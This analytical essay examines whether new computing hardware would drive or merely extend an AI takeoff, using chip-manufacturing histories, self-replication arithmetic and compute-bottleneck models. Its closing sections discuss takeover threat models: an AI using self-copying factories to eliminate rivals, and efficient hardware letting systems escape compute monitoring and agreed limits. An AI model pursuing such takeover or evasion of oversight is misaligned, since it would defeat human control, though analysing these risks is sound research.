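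Automated laboratories can produce new data faster. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. In many cases the software had probably misidentified known compounds with disordered atoms as new, ordered ones. The robots sped up the mixing and heating, but the software interpreted the results unreliably, and such errors can misdirect the next round of experiments. A superintelligence should be much better at interpreting results, so this is a weakness of the laboratory's software more than of automated experimentation.

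### Results that exist only in simulation

Also in 2023, Google DeepMind used a neural network and DFT to predict about 380,000 stable new crystals. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them, but calculations were the only evidence for nearly all the rest. Such a list can suggest materials for a better memory device, but it doesn't show how to make them or how they will behave after a billion write cycles.

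Chip design is a more favourable case. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a general-purpose processor that AI agents designed from its instruction set down to the final layout. The processor treats a program as a network of nodes and repeatedly rewrites connected pairs. Each rewrite affects only a small part of the network, so the processor can do many at once and keep data in small memories close by. On 25 test programs, Frostbite did an average of 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional core. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) notes that people chose the programs and let the agents tune the design on ten of them.

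On the other 15 programs, the advantage was 3.83-fold, according to Downing (2026), *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. The agents must therefore have gained about sixfold on the programs they could tune for. The comparison was with an in-order core, a simple processor that runs instructions in the order the program lists them. That is a reasonable standard for efficiency, because simple cores usually do more work per joule than large, fast ones. However, three of the programs were 64 times smaller than in the standard benchmark, which may favour a chip with small local memories.

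All of these results come from before anyone had made the chip. Early estimates were poor even when compared only with later simulations. Architect Labs deleted the agents' first plan, a 141-page document, after the first detailed circuit design because many of its numbers were far off. Simulations of a finished layout are usually much more reliable because they use chip factories' mathematical models of their transistors, which are based on measurements of real ones. Even then, Vaire's simulations predicted a 50% energy saving for its reversible chip, but the measured savings were 29 to 44%.

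Frostbite's agents could rely on factory models because they rearranged ordinary transistors without changing the transistors themselves. A superintelligence could also use factory models to design adiabatic CMOS or capacitor-based analog arrays. No factory model exists for a millivolt switch or a new memory material, and making one would require building many of the devices and measuring how they vary.

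## How long new computing hardware takes to reach mass production

After a device works in the laboratory, it still has to be developed until a factory can make it by the million. For chips, this has taken from a few years to several decades, although the people involved were often in no great hurry.

### From the first device to the factory

The fin-shaped transistors that cut leakage have a thin upright channel with the gate wrapped around three sides. According to the IEEE, a professional association for engineers, researchers at Hitachi demonstrated the first one in 1989. Chenming Hu's group at Berkeley developed the idea further, and Intel brought it to market in 2012, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Getting from the first demonstration to market took 23 years, but chipmakers spent much of that time waiting. Hu told the IEEE (2020) that chipmakers held off for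 a decade after the Berkeley work because the older design "was not broken yet". A superintelligence that wanted a better transistor wouldn't have to wait for the old one to fail.

In the next design, the gate surrounds a stack of thin horizontal sheets. IBM presented its version, the nanosheet, in 2015. In May 2021, it announced a 2-nanometre test chip built this way, with about 50 billion transistors (IBM, 2021; Ward-Foxton, 2021, *IBM Unveils World's First 2 nm Chip*). Names like "2-nanometre" now refer to a generation of manufacturing, not the size of any part. Samsung started mass production of a stacked-sheet process in June 2022, according to SemiWiki's *FinFET Wiki*. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, followed in late 2025 with its own 2-nanometre process (TSMC, 2026).

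Samsung's early date is a little misleading, because a factory can start mass production while its yield, the share of chips that work, is still low. In *TSMC opens up 2nm wafer fab, races to mass production*, Clarke cites reports that TSMC's 2-nanometre process had a yield of 60 to 70% several months before volume production, and writes that Samsung struggled to reach commercial yields at both 3 and 2 nanometres.

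In June 2026, IBM (2026) announced the first chip technology below 1 nanometre. It stacks transistors by bonding two wafers together, which fits nearly 100 billion on a fingernail-sized chip, about twice the density of the 2021 chip. IBM projects up to 70% better energy efficiency and says the technology could reach production in as little as five years. So far, IBM has shown that the bonding works and that inverters, which are among the simplest logic circuits, switch as expected. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that the team still has to deal with thermal noise and fit the chip into existing computer systems.

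If 70% better means 1.7 times as many operations per joule, conventional chips would need about eleven such steps to achieve the 300-fold gain that Ho and colleagues think they have left. If it means 70% less energy per operation, they would need five.

No one yet sells carbon-nanotube transistors in volume. Groups at Delft and IBM made the first ones in 1998, using a rolled-up sheet of carbon as the channel. A Stanford team built a simple computer with 178 of them in 2013, and an MIT team built a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 in 2019. The main difficulty is that about a third of nanotubes normally come out metallic, and a metallic tube can't switch off. Even if only 0.01% of the tubes were metallic, a chip with 100 billion transistors and one tube in each would contain ten million metallic tubes. The MIT team arranged its circuits to tolerate some metallic tubes, and chip plants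 have since made nanotube transistors on a small scale.

| Technology | First demonstration | Volume production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-shaped transistor | 1989 | 2012 | 23 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 |
| Stacked-sheet transistor, from IBM's 2015 nanosheet | 2015 | 2022 (Samsung), 2025 (TSMC) | 7–10 |
| 2-nanometre chip, from IBM's test chip | 2021 | 2025 (TSMC's own process) | 4.5 |
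| Sub-1-nanometre chip | 2026 | 2031 at the earliest, roughly | 5 or more |
| Carbon-nanotube transistor | 1998 | none | 28 so far |

The time to mass production depends heavily on the chosen starting point. Toshiba engineers wrapped a gate all the way around a channel in 1988. Counting from then, the stacked sheet took more than thirty years to reach production at Samsung. The short intervals in the table start from a chip that already resembled the product, so they leave out the years of research before it. A technology also takes time to spread after production begins. IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* puts widespread adoption of 2-nanometre devices near the end of the decade.

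### Where the years went in one case

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography has the best-documented history. Lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Both air and glass absorb it, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They make the light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, hitting each droplet twice.

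Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, began considering extreme ultraviolet lithography for chips in 1984 and presented his first images in 1986, but his audience didn't believe him. American researchers submitted a proposal to the US government that year, and its reviewers replied that chips would never need such small features, according to VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. Substantial funding came in 1992, when Intel approved $200 million for its own research. The US Department of Energy later stopped funding the work, and in 1997 an Intel-led consortium took over the cost.

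The consortium wanted a machine ready for factories in 2004. In 2001 ASML, the Dutch company that now makes all EUV machines, had only a small team with modest resources building a prototype. Engineers had found ways to keep using the older light sources, which made EUV less urgent. ASML shipped prototypes in 2006 and a pre-production machine in 2010, but phones with EUV-made chips didn't go on sale until 2019.

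*Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own account, explains those last nine years. The light source was too weak to print wafers at an affordable rate, and it took years to reach the 250 watts needed for 125 wafers an hour. Chipmakers also had to change their masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern), light-sensitive coatings and design software, and each change affected the others.

The dates in the table come from these histories. The division of each stage into waiting, thinking and physical work is a rough estimate, because nobody recorded it.

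| Stage | Dates | Total years | Waiting for money or demand | Thinking and design | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention, up to the first images | 1984–1986 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Laboratory experiments | 1986–1997 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Building prototypes and the pre-production machine | 1997–2010 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Raising output and yield | 2010–2019 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 1984–2019 | 35 | 10 | 11 | 14 |

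Suppose a superintelligence thinks 10,000 times as fast as people and never has to wait for investors. The physical share s is then 14/35, or 0.4, and the speed-up formula gives

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10,000) ≈ 2.5.

A superintelligence would shorten the project from 35 years to 14. If it had to wait for money as long as people did, s would be 0.69 and the project would take 24 years. Removing the wait for money therefore saves about 10 years, almost as much as the 11 saved by removing the time people spend thinking.

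Better experiments would help more. If the superintelligence needed 2.3 times less physical work, the advantage Jaffe and Sherburn measured for Claude Opus 5.5 on AI research tasks, the 14 years would shrink to about six. To finish in one year, it would need 14 times less physical work. That is conceivable for an AI far better than Opus 5.5, but it would have to get mirrors, coatings, masks and light sources right with very few failed attempts. The consortia of the late 1990s, whose plans assumed few surprises, allowed roughly six to nine years to go from laboratory systems to commercial machines.

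EUV lithography was particularly hard to bring to mass production because nearly every part of the machine was new. A superintelligence could choose hardware that is easier to manufacture.

### From a new design to a new industry

The quickest way to mass-produce new hardware is to make a new design on an existing production line. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that customers need two to three years to design a complex chip for a new process and another one or two to get it into volume production. Fast thinking could cut the design time to days. The wafers would still have to go through the factory, which takes well over three months with modern processes, according to the same article. Plants can rush a few test wafers past the queues, but not a whole month's production.

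If the first design worked, finished chips could arrive in four or five months, including mask-making and packaging. One failed attempt would add three or four months. Adiabatic CMOS and capacitor-based analog arrays could both be made this way. But the new chips would displace others, because TSMC is already so short of capacity that it is converting some 5-nanometre lines to 3 nanometres.

A new process usually needs a new factory, or fab. SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, with "no shortcuts". Wei was responding to a question about Elon Musk's plan to build his own fabs, so he had a reason to make the task sound hard. But TSMC's own schedules are consistent with his estimate. Its board approved a 2-nanometre fab in early 2022, and volume production started in late 2025. In Arizona, TSMC had finished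 constructing its second fab by January 2026, but even on an accelerated schedule it planned to start volume production in the second half of 2027.

Much of the delay comes from installing equipment and raising the yield. Lack of money doesn't explain it, since TSMC planned to spend $52 to $56 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, and its customers' customers told its chief executive, C.C. Wei, that its chips were the bottleneck in building AI data centres. Raising the yield is slow because some defects show up only when engineers test finished wafers, which take more than three months to make. A ramp-up of one to two years therefore has room for only about three to seven full rounds of production and testing, one after another. A superintelligence could learn more from each round, but it couldn't do much to shorten one.

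Familiar manufacturing processes reach mass production faster. *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that in April 2026 TSMC said it was adding a 3-nanometre fab to an existing site in Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2027. Preparations may have started well before the announcement, but the example suggests that a well-organised builder with suppliers nearby might need less than two years to reach volume production.

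Equipment production is harder to speed up. An EUV machine has 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers. In 2022 ASML was trying to raise output from about 40 machines a year to 60, and its main difficulty was getting its suppliers to expand. To build many more fabs at once, an AI would have to speed up all of those companies or replace them.

Hardware that existing equipment can't make needs a new manufacturing base. This category includes EUV, carbon nanotubes, dense superconducting memory and molecular computers. The minimum times in the table are estimates for a superintelligence with plenty of money and cooperation.

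| Route | Human pace | Shortest plausible time | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design on an existing line | 3–5 years | 4–12 months | passes through the fab |
| New process in a new fab | 3–5 years after the process is ready to transfer, longer from the first device | 1.5–3 years | construction, equipment and yield |
| New manufacturing base | 20–35 years | 5–15 years, without self-replication | developing the tools, then all of the above |

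The route with the largest possible gain in efficiency is therefore also the slowest, unless its factories can build more of themselves.

### Seventy-nine doublings

Suppose someone has a single machine that places one atom at a time and can also build a copy of itself. After n doublings there are 2^n machines, and

2^79 ≈ 6 × 10^23,

which is the number of atoms in 12 grams of carbon. If each machine then places one atom, the 12 grams are done. At one doubling an hour, the 79 doublings take a little over three days. At one a month they take more than six and a half years.

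Making computers would require far fewer machines. A link-and-joint computer that matched Microsoft's Maia 200 would have about 1.2 × 10^16 atoms. If each machine placed a million atoms a second, building a million of these computers a day would require 1.4 × 10^11 machines. Growing from one machine to that many would take 37 doublings, or a day and a half at one doubling an hour and about three years at one a month.

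The doubling time depends on the machine's size and speed:

doubling time = atoms in the machine / atoms it places per second.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler assumed that a self-copying machine would have a billion atoms and place a million a second, so it could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. At one atom a second, it would take 32 years. A microscope that placed two atoms an hour would need 57,000 years to place a billion, so today's equipment is too slow to build the first machine and start an hourly doubling.

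Several things have to exist before the first doubling:

- a set of reactions that can build every part of the machine, including its tools
- a clean supply of raw materials
- a drive, a source of power and a way to remove heat
- stored or transmitted instructions for the whole sequence of steps
- a way to find and correct errors

CBN has demonstrated only a few of the reactions, and cells have everything on the list but make soft machines. If getting from either one to the first copy takes five years, it hardly matters whether the doublings then take three days or six. Anyone who expects molecular computers within weeks has to explain how the first machine could be built that quickly, because the doubling arithmetic only covers growth after that machine exists.

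### How fast could industry double?

Ordinary robots and factories could also replicate, though much more slowly. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, describes whole sets of factories making the parts for more factories, rather than single robots copying themselves. One of its estimates divides the value of American manufacturing's equipment and buildings, $5.4 trillion, by the value the sector adds in a year, $2.6 trillion. (The note gives these figures in billions by mistake, which doesn't affect the ratio.) The result is a doubling time of about two years, which Forethought expects better AI management to reduce to a year or less.

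Another estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises the payback time to one or two years, and free AI labour lowers it to about one year. Elsewhere, the same note puts the initial doubling time at "a few years". A range of one to three years seems fair.

The doubling time could then fall as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the number of robots. If it takes three, and the first doubling takes a year, the total time is

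3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 6 years.

By the end of those six years, the doubling time would be less than a week. The series adds up to two years with one doubling per step, and to ten years with five doublings per step. The formula eventually allows infinitely fast growth, so Forethought uses living things to set a limit on how fast growth can get.

| Example | Doubling time | Thousandfold growth | 79 doublings |
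|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's factories, according to Yudkowsky and Soares | 1 hour | 10 hours | 3.3 days |
| Fruit flies, in ideal conditions | days (3 assumed here) | 1 month | 8 months |
| Grass or algae | a week or less | 10 weeks | 1.5 years |
| Rats, in good conditions | 6 weeks | 14 months | 9 years |
| Robot-run industry, at first | about 1 year | 10 years | 79 years |

The last column is for starting with a single machine. Robot-run industry would start with the world's existing factories, so it would need far fewer than 79 doublings.

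In the discussion under *A history of the future 2025-2040*, a fictional forecast, readers and the author disagreed about how fast a robotic economy could grow. One commenter thought a robotic factory could easily double in about a year, because recent Tesla factories took about a year to build and make roughly their own weight in products annually. Technology nearer the physical limits, the commenter added, would probably grow more like grass or algae. Another reader objected that AI progress in the scenario seemed to slow down around 2030. The author answered that it didn't, but that the AIs would still sometimes need expensive experiments and raw intelligence would no longer be the bottleneck. A reply to this was that superintelligence might need only a year or two to build a robotic economy that could grow about as fast as grass, whereas the author seemed to expect doubling times of around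 a year for decades.

The two sides are closer on growth rates than that response suggests. The scenario's robot workforce grows from 3 billion human equivalents in 2036 to 4.5 trillion in 2040, doubling every four and a half months. The sides disagree more about how soon a much faster kind of industry could appear. The Tesla comparison is also generous, because a car factory makes its own weight in cars, not in the presses and circuit boards needed to build another factory. Algae prove that solar-powered replicators can double in a week, but they copy an existing design, and a new kind of factory would first have to be developed.

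Estimates of how long industrial growth would take depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. In *All of kokotajlod's Comments + Replies*, kokotajlod calculates that a billion-kilogram colony on Mercury could dismantle the planet in about four years if it doubled every month. Another forum user pointed out that the study under discussion had assumed each solar collector would take five years to build. If the colony doubled every five years instead, the same growth would take more than 230 years.

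For computing hardware, how fast industry doubles on average may matter less than how fast its slowest essential part doubles. Forethought warns that growth could stall if one kind of equipment improves more slowly than the rest. Robots need chips, so a robot industry could double every year only if its chip fabs did too, along with the EUV machines inside them and the thousands of companies that supply the parts.

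## How much takeoff arguments depend on a hardware leap

A takeoff argument depends on a hardware leap to the extent that its conclusion changes without one. If new hardware drives the takeoff, then without it the takeoff slows down or never starts. If new hardware only raises the level the takeoff can reach, the takeoff still starts on schedule but ends at a lower level. If new hardware is just one of the things a finished superintelligence would build, the takeoff doesn't change.

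In Yudkowsky's 2008 thought experiment, better hardware drives the takeoff because emulated engineers run on the chips they design, though he did not believe this would happen. In his 2013 account, the takeoff begins with software, and better hardware raises the limit on how far it can go. Yudkowsky and Soares treat better hardware as a product of superintelligence, as does Cotra. Omohundro thought it could either drive a takeoff or be a product of superintelligence, depending on whether nanotechnology or advanced AI came first. Forethought counts better chips as one of three things that could drive a takeoff. Cannell thinks Yudkowsky's argument needs new hardware to raise the limit, and he argues that the limit can't rise very far.

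### Algorithms first, nanotechnology last

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument" of the book. They think humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if such technology were impossible, and the book's takeover scenario deliberately leaves it out. But this claim is about who would win once a superintelligence exists, not how quickly AI reaches that level.

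Several of Cannell's readers pointed out that in Yudkowsky's 2013 account, better algorithms come first and nanotechnology last. Yudkowsky's reason was that an investment that returns 100-fold in a year is far worse than one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the hourly gains compound for a year, they multiply to about 6,300-fold. An AI would therefore improve its code before it built chip factories.

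Cannell replied that the same passage supports his reading. Yudkowsky expected improvements to the code to run out eventually. Without nanotechnology, the AI would then have to wait for ordinary chip factories. Cannell thinks the improvements would run out early, because he considers the brain's learning methods close to the best possible.

So the two sides disagree mainly about software. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell agreed that if an AI has no easy route to vastly more efficient molecular computers, the main crux for a fast takeoff is how much software can still improve.

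### A brain the size of a factory

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Cannell published that essay, didn't see why efficiency mattered so much. He wrote that a superintelligence could make "a brain the size of a factory" and power it with ordinary electricity. He thought 10 to 30 orders of magnitude were available without packing more computing into the same space. Cannell allows 10 watts for one brain. A gigawatt power plant produces 8 orders of magnitude more than that, and the Sun about 26, so Habryka's range requires much more than a power plant.

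Cannell replied that a one-gigawatt power plant could run about a million graphics chips, but NVIDIA was making fewer than 100,000 of its best ones a year. A data centre that size would cost over $100 billion. Cannell, who ran a marketplace for renting graphics chips, also thought it largely unrealistic for an AI to get even ten times as many by renting or hacking.

Those figures date from 2023, and companies have since built data centres on nearly that scale, which took them about three years. Habryka was right that builders can get around a limit on efficiency by making more chips, but this is slow, as Cannell argued. If chip output doubled every year, a tenfold increase would take a little over three years and a 100,000-fold increase about 17.

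Cannell accepted that energy would not be a tight limit for early human-level AI, but he expected it to become one for a superintelligence. Another reader added that training is also a problem. If training a human-level AI takes 10^28 operations, then under the usual scaling rules a model 10,000 times larger needs 10,000 times as much data and therefore 10^36 operations. The reader expected earlier, smaller AIs to have made human labour obsolete long before anyone could train such a model. Running many copies of one trained model avoids most of this extra computation, but the copies are no smarter than the original.

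A commenter on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* made a more general argument against Cannell: either better software or better hardware could be enough for a takeoff, so a sceptic has to rule out both. "It only takes one loophole," the commenter wrote. The strength of this argument depends on whether the routes would fail for separate reasons. For example, if three independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, there is a 66% chance that at least one works. If all three depend on the same thing, such as whether thinking can replace experiments, the chance could be close to 30%.

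### What a leap adds to the total

Forethought estimates how far each of three kinds of progress could go. It measures them in effective compute, where halving the computation an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the hardware.

- Better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude.
- Better chip technology could add about 2 with the present kind of chip and about 6 in total at the Landauer limit. Reversible computing could add more.
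- Making more chips could add about 5 if they ran on energy captured on Earth, and another 9 if they used all the Sun's output.

A leap to new hardware is therefore worth about 4 orders of magnitude, the difference between 2 and 6.

| Kinds of progress included | Total with a leap | Total without | Share of the orders of magnitude lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | 14 | 22% |
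| The same, plus more chips on Earth | 23 | 19 | 17% |
| The same, plus all the Sun's energy | 32 | 28 | 13% |

These percentages make the loss look small because they are percentages of orders of magnitude. Without the leap, the final effective compute is 10,000 times smaller. The percentages are the better guide if each tenfold increase in compute makes an AI smarter by a similar amount, as past progress with language models roughly suggests. The factor of 10,000 matters more for a task that needs a fixed number of operations.

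The size of the leap is also uncertain. Forethought assumes that each operation erases 10 bits. If each erases 300, the leap is only about 2.4 orders of magnitude beyond the CMOS ceiling. If reversible hardware for neural networks reached the limit calculated earlier, about 10^23 multiplications per joule, the leap would be about 8 orders of magnitude, and the loss in the third row would be 30%.

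The estimate for software is the least certain. Forethought starts from the 10^24 operations a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, and supposes that GPT-6 would need 10^29. If GPT-6's operations were as useful as the brain's, software would have to improve by 5 orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as a person. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 more, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution produces poor designs. The estimate of 12 is the midpoint of the resulting range, 9 to 15.

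Cannell agrees with the starting point, since he puts the brain at 10^23 to 10^25 operations, but he disagrees with the addition because he thinks the brain is already close to the limit. If software gave only 5 orders of magnitude, the third row would fall from 16 to 12, a loss of 25%. Hardware therefore makes up more of the total on Cannell's view of software, and he also doubts that the hardware gains will happen.

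### Faster progress on ordinary chips

Data from 2026 offer a partial test of whether AI progress can speed up without a new computing substrate. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

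*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis by the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

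OpenAI achieved this with conventional silicon, so a speed-up of this kind doesn't require molecular computers or reversible logic, though OpenAI may still have needed more chips. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of accumulated research and underused computing power at once. If so, the steep line reflects a period of catching up and may soon flatten. Averaged over all four years, the loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier pace.

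Loss also fails to reflect much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although OpenAI's models improved greatly. Most of those gains came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards success. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage. When OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, two broad indices of AI capability showed no break in trend, according to Techkoll.

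Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are a clearer case of new methods speeding up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures began rising faster around the time these models arrived. But the models also use more computation for each answer, so the gain did not come purely from software.

A takeoff needs each speed-up to help cause the next. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts begun in 2024, a pseudonymous writer argues that AI progress hasn't shown this yet. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, and Anthropic's did so once, in late 2025. Each company may have sped up simply because it adopted large-scale training in reasoning, Anthropic later than OpenAI.

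### Whether software progress needs more computers

A common objection to a software-driven takeoff is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the supply of chips is fixed, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Growth in computing power already complicates estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for that brings AI's share below 50%.

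In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, a million times as much research labour gives about 2,000 times the progress. More labour always helps in this model, though by less and less.

Economists often use a formula that can have a ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies it to AI research, with L for research labour and K for compute, both set to 1 at present. Weighing the two equally gives

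speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative and L grows without limit, the L term vanishes and the speed approaches 2^(−1/ρ) × K. Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI has used a value of about −0.4, based on American manufacturing, to argue that a software-only takeoff would soon fizzle out.

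Past efficiency gains help show how many years of progress these ceilings represent. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a total of about 44 times if the two gains multiply. At that pace, a gain of 5 orders of magnitude would take about 18 years.

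| ρ | Highest speed with today's compute | Time to gain 5 orders of magnitude at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 9 years |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 3 years |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 7 months |
| −0.15 | 102 times | 2 months |

These times are rough estimates. They are too short if new ideas get harder to find. They are too long if efficiency has risen faster in large models than in small ones, which may well be the case because many new algorithms help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks such algorithms weaken the case for a takeoff on fixed hardware, but probably only slightly.

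*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives several reasons to expect ρ to be closer to zero in AI research than in factories. The economic estimates of ρ come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. Those estimates also account for adding workers but not for making them smarter. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

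A commenter on the post showed that the formula gives strange results when extrapolated this far. Because it treats labour and compute alike, it implies that a company with today's staff and a single abacus would do AI research only a few times faster if it replaced the abacus with modern chips. This is a good reason not to trust a ceiling of 6, although it doesn't show what the true ceiling is.

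The post's own estimate for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. If that is right, a shortage of compute would slow a takeoff only in its later stages. The post also estimates a 10 to 40% chance of gaining at least 5 orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

If the sceptics are right about compute, hardware matters more to a takeoff. At the ceiling, the speed of progress is proportional to K, so ten times as much compute makes research ten times as fast, whether it comes from better chips or from more of them. A hardware leap would then help drive the takeoff, but only if the takeoff lasted long enough for factories to make the new chips. By the earlier estimates, that would take at least several months for a new design on an existing production line and 18 months or more for a new process.

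### Power, size and control

A hardware leap would matter most for what AI could do after the easy software gains had run out. The table shows how long a one-gigawatt site would take to perform the 10^36 operations of the factory-sized training run, and how much power would be needed to match a gigawatt of today's best chips. It assumes peak efficiency and ignores the energy needed to fetch data.

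| Hardware | Time for 10^36 operations on one gigawatt | Power needed to match a gigawatt of today's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 200 | 2.4 million years | 1 gigawatt |
| CMOS ceiling, central estimate | 6,700 years | 3 megawatts |
| Landauer limit, 300 erasures per operation | 26 years | 11 kilowatts |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation | 11 months | 380 watts |

Even at their limit, conventional chips would need thousands of power plants or much better algorithms to finish such a run in a useful time. Hardware near the Landauer limit might need only one plant.

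The last column matters for who could run advanced AI. A system that needs a gigawatt requires a huge building with its own grid connection, which governments can find and inspect. One that needs 11 kilowatts could run in an ordinary house. Tadepalli sees the importance of research compute as a reason to restrict it, but such rules would be much harder to enforce after a hardware leap. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, would instead have companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. More efficient chips wouldn't loosen a limit on loss, but they could let people outside the agreement train models that exceed it.

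The first owner of a new technology might be the only one able to make it in its early years. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a lead of a few months could use self-copying molecular factories to eliminate every rival. A hardware leap made in ordinary chip plants would be harder to monopolise, because other companies could buy similar equipment and copy the design.
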